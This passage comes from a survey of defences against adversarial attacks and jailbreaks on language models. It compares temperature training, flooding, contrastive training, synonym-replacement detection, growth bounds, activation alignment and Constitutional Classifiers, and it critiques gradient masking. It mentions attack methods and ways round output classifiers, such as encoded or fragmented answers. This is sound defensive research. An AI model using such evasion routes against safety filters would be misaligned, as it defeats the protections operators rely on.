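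GCG suffixes are often about 20 tokens long, well beyond these limits. Chen and colleagues point out that no sensible detector could resist every suffix of that length, because 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request harmless, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Yet when they attacked smoothed defences with 20-token suffixes, measured robustness stayed above 60%. They take this as a sign that randomness was preventing the attack from finding adversarial examples that existed.

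All these methods certify the response to a single prompt. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses the harder case of a conversation, where an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages.

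## Other alternatives to plain adversarial training

Defences without a certificate have to be tested against the same attacks as adversarial training, and they can look more robust than they are for the same reasons. Several have beaten adversarial training in at least one published comparison, but most of those comparisons lack a check for gradient masking, in which a defence makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

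### Training at a high temperature

Lowering a classifier's temperature after training only hides adversarial examples, because an attacker can undo the change. Raina and colleagues tried to prevent this by dividing the logits by a temperature of 200 during training and then running the classifier at the normal temperature of 1.

With two labels, the correct logit has to exceed the other by about 2.9 at $T=1$ to give the correct label a probability of 95%. At $T=200$, this margin has to be about 589. Training at the high temperature therefore pushes the logits far apart. Raina and colleagues suggest that this leaves each text further from the boundary between labels, so an attack is less likely to push it across.

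That can't be the whole explanation. If training multiplied every margin by 200, including those of altered texts, the model would give every text the same label as before. Robustness improves only if margins grow by a larger factor than the effect of a word substitution.

One possible reason is that a high temperature keeps the model learning from texts it already classifies correctly. A text's effect on the margin during training is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. For a text with a margin of 4, $1-p$ is 0.018 at $T=1$ and 0.495 at $T=200$, so the text has little effect in ordinary training, while high-temperature training continues to raise its margin. Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

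They also rescaled gradients to a fixed length, which limited the loss of clean accuracy. Rescaling made DDi-AT look three times as robust as it was, so a temperature check is essential for these results. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews after that check.

| Training | Clean: $T=1$ | Clean: $T=200$ | TextFooler: $T=1$ | TextFooler: $T=200$ | PWWS: $T=1$ | PWWS: $T=200$ |
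|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 87.6% | 18.8% | 26.8% | 21.4% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 88.6% | 87.8% | 17.7% | 24.6% | 25.2% | 31.5% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 88.0% | 19.5% | 25.2% | 24.6% | 30.0% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 86.4% | 15.1% | 27.4% | 23.5% | 30.9% |
| Data augmentation | 87.1% | 87.1% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 26.1% | 31.4% |

Ordinary training at $T=200$ does better under both attacks than any of the adversarial methods at $T=1$. Adversarial training adds almost nothing to the high temperature, although Raina and colleagues conclude that the two are complementary because the high temperature improves every method. Under TextFooler, the four combinations score between 24.6% and 27.4%, and the high temperature alone scores 26.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the differences mean little.

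The augmentation examples came from DeepWordBug. Against that same attack, augmentation alone reached 37.4% accuracy, and adding the high temperature lowered this slightly to 36.4%. The high temperature alone did nearly as well, at 35.2%.

The gain is probably real, although Raina and colleagues did not use the strictest check available. They fitted the temperature to clean texts instead of searching for the most damaging one. A model with widely separated logits should be overconfident at the normal temperature, and for overconfident models, fitting had worked about as well as searching. The training method is also easy to tune, because robustness peaked at similar training temperatures for all four attacks, though accuracy fell at very high temperatures.

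### Flooding

Flooding also changes how a model learns from texts it already gets right, but in the opposite direction. Ishida and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to reduce ordinary overfitting. If $J_0$ is the usual training loss and $b$ a small positive number called the flooding level, training minimises

$$J = |J_0 - b| + b$$

When the usual loss $J_0$ is above $b$, $J$ equals $J_0$. Below $b$, the sign of the gradient reverses, so training pushes $J_0$ back up. With $b = 0.1$ and $J_0 = 0.04$, for example, $J$ is 0.16, and training can lower $J$ only by raising $J_0$. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label, so flooding keeps the model from becoming much more confident than that on its training data.

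In *Flooding-X* (2022), Liu and colleagues claimed that flooding makes BERT more robust without any adversarial training. Zhu and Rao could not confirm this in a single re-test on one dataset. They trained BERT on SST-2 with the flooding levels from *Flooding-X* and attacked it with TextFooler. Accuracy under attack was 4.9%, 7.5% and 4.1% at levels of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05, compared with 7.0% for ordinary BERT. At the best level, the model got about four more answers right out of 872 than ordinary BERT did.

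Flooding did somewhat better when Zhu and Rao added it to adversarial training, with $b = 0.1$. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

| Method | BERT on SST-2 | With flooding | DeBERTa on AG News | With flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 8.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% |
| InfoBERT | 6.3% | 6.8% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| TAVAT | 14.6% | 11.2% | 25.6% | 21.1% |

Only FreeLB's gain on SST-2 is large enough to note, and even that is close to what chance could produce. TAVAT lost robustness on both SST-2 and AG News.

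Zhu and Rao did not rescale the temperature before running TextFooler. Since flooding limits confidence, it is unlikely to create the illusion of robustness that overconfidence can. But if some of TAVAT's measured robustness came from overconfidence, flooding would make the model look less robust without making it easier to fool. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Contrastive training

Contrastive training teaches a model to give an altered text nearly the same internal representation as the original. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, apply it to BERT before the usual training on labelled examples. If $z$ is the vector for a text, $z'$ the vector for its altered version, and $z_0, \dots, z_Q$ a list that contains $z'$ and the vectors of many other texts, the loss is

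$$-\log\frac{e^{\,z\cdot z'/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\,z\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when $z$ is close to $z'$ and far from everything else on the list. It involves no labels, so any collection of text will do.

The altered versions come from an attack that computes the direction in which moving the sentence's vector $z$ raises the loss fastest, then picks the word with the largest gradient. A second copy of BERT suggests replacements for that word, and the attack keeps the one that moves $z$ furthest in that direction. It repeats this for several words. The same attack, aimed at the classification loss, is fast enough to generate new adversarial examples for every batch, so Meng and colleagues could compare contrastive training with a thorough form of input-space training.

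The table shows TextFooler's success rate. DBpedia is a collection of encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 topics.

| Training | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 94.3% | 99.0% | 79.3% |
| Contrastive, then ordinary | 80.7% | 88.2% | 87.8% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial | 25.1% | 52.4% | 75.3% | 16.5% |
| Contrastive, then adversarial | 23.5% | 50.1% | 74.4% | 14.8% |

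Contrastive training improves robustness, but far less than adversarial training does. Combining the two lowered the attack success rate by 0.8 to 3.3 points compared with adversarial training alone, in all 16 pairings of dataset and attack. Clean accuracy changed by at most one point.

The combination may add so little because adversarial training alone already brings the vectors of a text and its adversarial version close together. On AG News, the average distance between them was 2.4 after ordinary training, 1.8 after contrastive training, and 0.7 after adversarial training. Adding contrastive training to adversarial training left the distance at 0.7.

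The results for adversarial training are among the best for any input-space method. On AG News, they imply about 71% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 51.5% for FreeLB++ in Li and colleagues' benchmark, though the limits on the attacker differ. Generating new examples for every batch may partly explain these results. However, the training attack accepts substitutes with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, the same loose limit under which Morris and colleagues found that substitutions often changed the meaning. The model may therefore have partly learned to keep its label when the meaning changes.

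Meng and colleagues tried adversarial examples made against a different model, though they did not check the models' confidence. On AG News, TextFooler examples made against the ordinary model fooled the contrastive one 19.7% of the time, far below the 80.7% for a direct attack. So the direct attack was working, and there is no sign of masking in the contrastive model. They do not report the same test for the adversarially trained models, where it would matter more because the gains are much larger.

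Contrastive training doesn't need labels, but this has brought limited benefits so far. When the training used DBpedia texts instead of film reviews, TextFooler attacks still succeeded 95.7% of the time on IMDB. Meng and colleagues expect larger text collections to work better, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

### Detecting and replacing altered words

A defence can also repair a text before classifying it. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, do this only for texts that look suspicious. Their method, ADFAR, works in three steps:

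1. BERT classifies the text and, through a second output, estimates whether someone has altered it. The second output learns this from TextFooler examples.
2. If the text seems unaltered, the first answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the system replaces about 30% of the words, rare ones first, with random choices from their more common synonyms. BERT then classifies the new version, and that answer counts.

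The preference for rare words is based on earlier evidence that attackers tend to replace words with less common synonyms. If an attacker has changed "touching" to "poignant", the random replacement may well change that to "moving" or back to "touching".

Bao and colleagues compared ADFAR with data augmentation, SAFER and DISP. DISP is an older method that uses one extra model to find altered words and another to restore them. The table shows accuracy, and the time per review on MR.

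| Defence | MR: clean | MR: TextFooler | IMDB: TextFooler | MNLI: TextFooler | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 16.9% | 12.4% | 11.3% | 15.7 ms |
| Data augmentation | 85.6% | 34.6% | 34.2% | 33.4% | – |
| DISP | 82.0% | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.1% | 38.9 ms |
| SAFER | 79.0% | 55.4% | 88.1% | 54.7% | 27.6 ms |
| ADFAR | 86.6% | 66.0% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 18.1 ms |

ADFAR's accuracy under attack is at least about twice that of augmentation, and ADFAR takes only 15% more time than undefended BERT. On MR, it also did well against two attacks whose examples it had not trained on, scoring 74.2% under PWWS and 70.4% under the genetic attack.

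Most of this robustness comes from the random replacement. When Bao and colleagues randomised every text without using the detector, accuracy under TextFooler on MR was even higher, at 72.8%, but clean accuracy fell to 85.0%. The detector's role is to protect ordinary texts from random replacement. It caught 84% of adversarial reviews, and 90% of the reviews it flagged were adversarial.

Masking is a serious possibility here, as it was for the smoothed classifiers, because the random replacements obstruct the attack's search. Bao and colleagues chose a higher replacement rate for testing than for training to confuse the attack. Raina and colleagues list randomness among the known causes of illusory robustness in image models. An attacker could average the scores over many runs, or build examples against the classifier with the randomisation switched off, but Bao and colleagues report neither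 test. PWWS and the genetic attack also search by score, so their low success doesn't rule out masking. Some of the gain is probably real, since replacing the attacker's word removes the cause of the error, but the size of the real gain is unknown.

Spelling correction is a simpler repair. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues proposed a model that recognises misspelled words before the text reaches the classifier. Developers can add such a model without retraining the classifier. Bouri and Saoud cite this work as evidence that spelling checkers can often deal with attacks on single characters, but they note that the checkers don't work against synonyms, which are spelled correctly. A corrector that looks at words one at a time also can't detect misspellings that produce real words, such as "god" for "good".

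### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Bouri and Saoud's own method tries to prevent any small change in the embeddings from having a large effect. A growth bound matrix $M$ contains an upper limit on how steeply each output of a layer can respond to each input:

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for every } x$$

If an attacker shifts the input by $\delta$, output $i$ can therefore change by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. The unit in the earlier interval example computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$, so its limits are 2 and 3. Replacing "touching" with "poignant" shifts the two coordinates by −0.2 and 0.4, so the output can change by at most $2\times0.2 + 3\times0.4 = 1.6$. It actually falls from 1.0 to −0.6, a change of exactly 1.6.

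Training adds all the limits to the usual loss $L$:

$$(1-\beta)\,L + \beta\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no search for adversarial examples and no list of synonyms. For a convolutional network, the limits come directly from the weights. The LSTM takes more work, but a pass over the IMDB data still took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bound propagation.

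The table shows accuracy on IMDB for a convolutional network (CNN) and a two-directional LSTM. ATFL is an input-space training method.

| Defence | CNN: clean | CNN: PWWS | CNN: PSO | LSTM: clean | LSTM: PWWS | LSTM: PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 89.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ATFL | 85.0% | 63.6% | 64.7% | 85.1% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 84.3% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
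| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| Growth bounds | 90.2% | 76.3% | 84.3% | 89.6% | 76.8% | 84.3% |

In these results, the method beats adversarial training under every attack without losing clean accuracy. It also beats ATFL by 3 to 8 points under all three attacks on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic.

Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", but it matches the accuracy under the PSO attack, so it isn't a certified figure. The bound on $F$ could in principle lead to a certificate, but they don't report the share of reviews for which a proof succeeds.

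Smaller limits in the matrix don't necessarily make a model more robust. The penalty cut the sum of the limits in the CNN from about 10,475 to 4,010, but shrinking all the outputs of the penalised layer and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate could achieve a similar reduction without changing any answer.

The results under PSO also look odd. With growth bounds, accuracy is about eight points higher under PSO than under PWWS, while for the other three defences the difference is less than two points. PSO may simply be weaker against this model, or its search may be failing because the model's scores barely respond to the changes it tries. Bouri and Saoud say that low sensitivity makes it hard for search-driven attacks to find effective changes, which is true of both robust models and models that mask their weaknesses. Rescaling the temperature would help to distinguish the two,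 especially for their BERT result of 90.6% under TextFooler.

### Aligning a chat model's activations

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that successful jailbreaks put a chat model into unusual internal states. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Theirs takes activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and has 65,536 features.

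They ran 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, and had another language model judge whether each one worked. Then they picked the 100 features most strongly associated with success. On average, 10.2 of these features were active at the end of a successful prompt, compared with 5.3 at the end of an unsuccessful one. Some difference was inevitable because they had chosen the features for their association with success.

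To train the model, they take $\bar z$, the average feature vector at the last token of the failed jailbreaks, and minimise

$$\|z(x) - \bar z\|^2$$

over the successful ones, where $z(x)$ is the feature vector at the last token of prompt $x$. Only small additions to the attention layers before layer 19 change. The model thus learns to process a working jailbreak as if it were one that it would refuse.

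On 1,988 held-out prompts, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.09%, and the model refused 3.0% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 3.5%. That is a much better balance than the adversarially trained models achieved on XSTest, although the benchmarks differ.

The training also seems to have made the model vulnerable to a few prompts it had refused before. Suresh and colleagues report that it blocked 90.4% of the jailbreaks that had worked, so those that still worked make up about 4.4% of all the test prompts. The remaining successful jailbreaks, about 2.6% of the test prompts (around 50), must be ones that the original model had refused. Some of these could be due to errors by the judge.

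The main weakness is that the training and test prompts come from the same random sample of WildJailbreak, so the 7% measures resistance to familiar types of attack. That resistance may not extend to other types, as CAT did well against several attacks but failed against Inpainting. Suresh and colleagues' main experiments include no new type of attack and no search for prompts that work against the retrained model. Because the test prompts were fixed in advance, gradient masking doesn't explain the result, but the result is also weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who adapts.

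They also did not compare their results with those of adversarial training, or of ordinary training to refuse the same prompts. The second comparison matters because, in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, ordinary refusal training produced most of the gain against several attacks.

Suresh and colleagues aligned the features of passages containing speech-recognition errors with those of clean versions. The share of questions answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the passages with errors and from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean ones. The gap between the two shrank by only about one point, so most of the improvement seems to come from practice with this kind of passage.

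### Separate input and output classifiers

Developers can also leave the chat model unchanged and add a filter. Suresh and colleagues tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that reads only the prompt, and it flagged 48.3% of their adversarial prompts. The comparison with their own method isn't quite fair, because their model had trained on prompts from the same collection. Still, the filter missed about half of a public set of jailbreaks, so it isn't enough without other defences.

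Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses separate classifier models to check both the prompt and the answer. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. Language models then generated examples for each rule, including translations and versions in known jailbreak styles, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on these examples. The output classifier reads the answer as the chat model writes it and can stop it partway through. This is still adversarial data augmentation in a sense, but only the classifiers are trained on the examples, so it can't damage the chat model's other abilities.

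In Anthropic's automated test, 86% of machine-written jailbreaks worked on the model without classifiers, and 4.4% worked on the model with classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

An early version of the system also withstood over 3,000 hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works for a whole list of forbidden questions. But it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week, and four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. So the best result against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different versions. Anthropic has since published a successor that aims to reduce cost and false refusals.

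### What each defence has to know about the attacker

These methods differ in how much their developers must guess about future attacks. The table lists what each method needs in advance and whether it was tested beyond that.

| Defence | What developers need in advance | Tests beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature | One attack, to choose the temperature | Yes, several attacks with no examples in training |
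| Flooding with adversarial training | The size of the shifts to train against | Yes, TextFooler |
| Contrastive training | A way to produce similar texts | Yes, but only other word substitutions |
| ADFAR | Examples from one attack and a synonym table | Yes, but only other word substitutions |
| Spelling correction | That the attacker will misspell words | Not applicable to correctly spelled substitutes |
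| Growth bounds | Nothing about particular words | Yes, several word-substitution attacks |
| Activation alignment | Thousands of jailbreaks, sorted by success | No |
| Input and output classifiers | Which content to forbid, plus sample jailbreaks | Yes, people free to choose their own methods |

An output classifier depends least on how an attacker words a request, because the harmful content has to appear in the answer. An attacker can still try to get the answer encoded or in harmless-looking pieces. Someone also has to define the forbidden content, which is feasible for instructions for making weapons. There is no equivalent for a film-review classifier, because it outputs only a label, and the label alone doesn't show that it is wrong.
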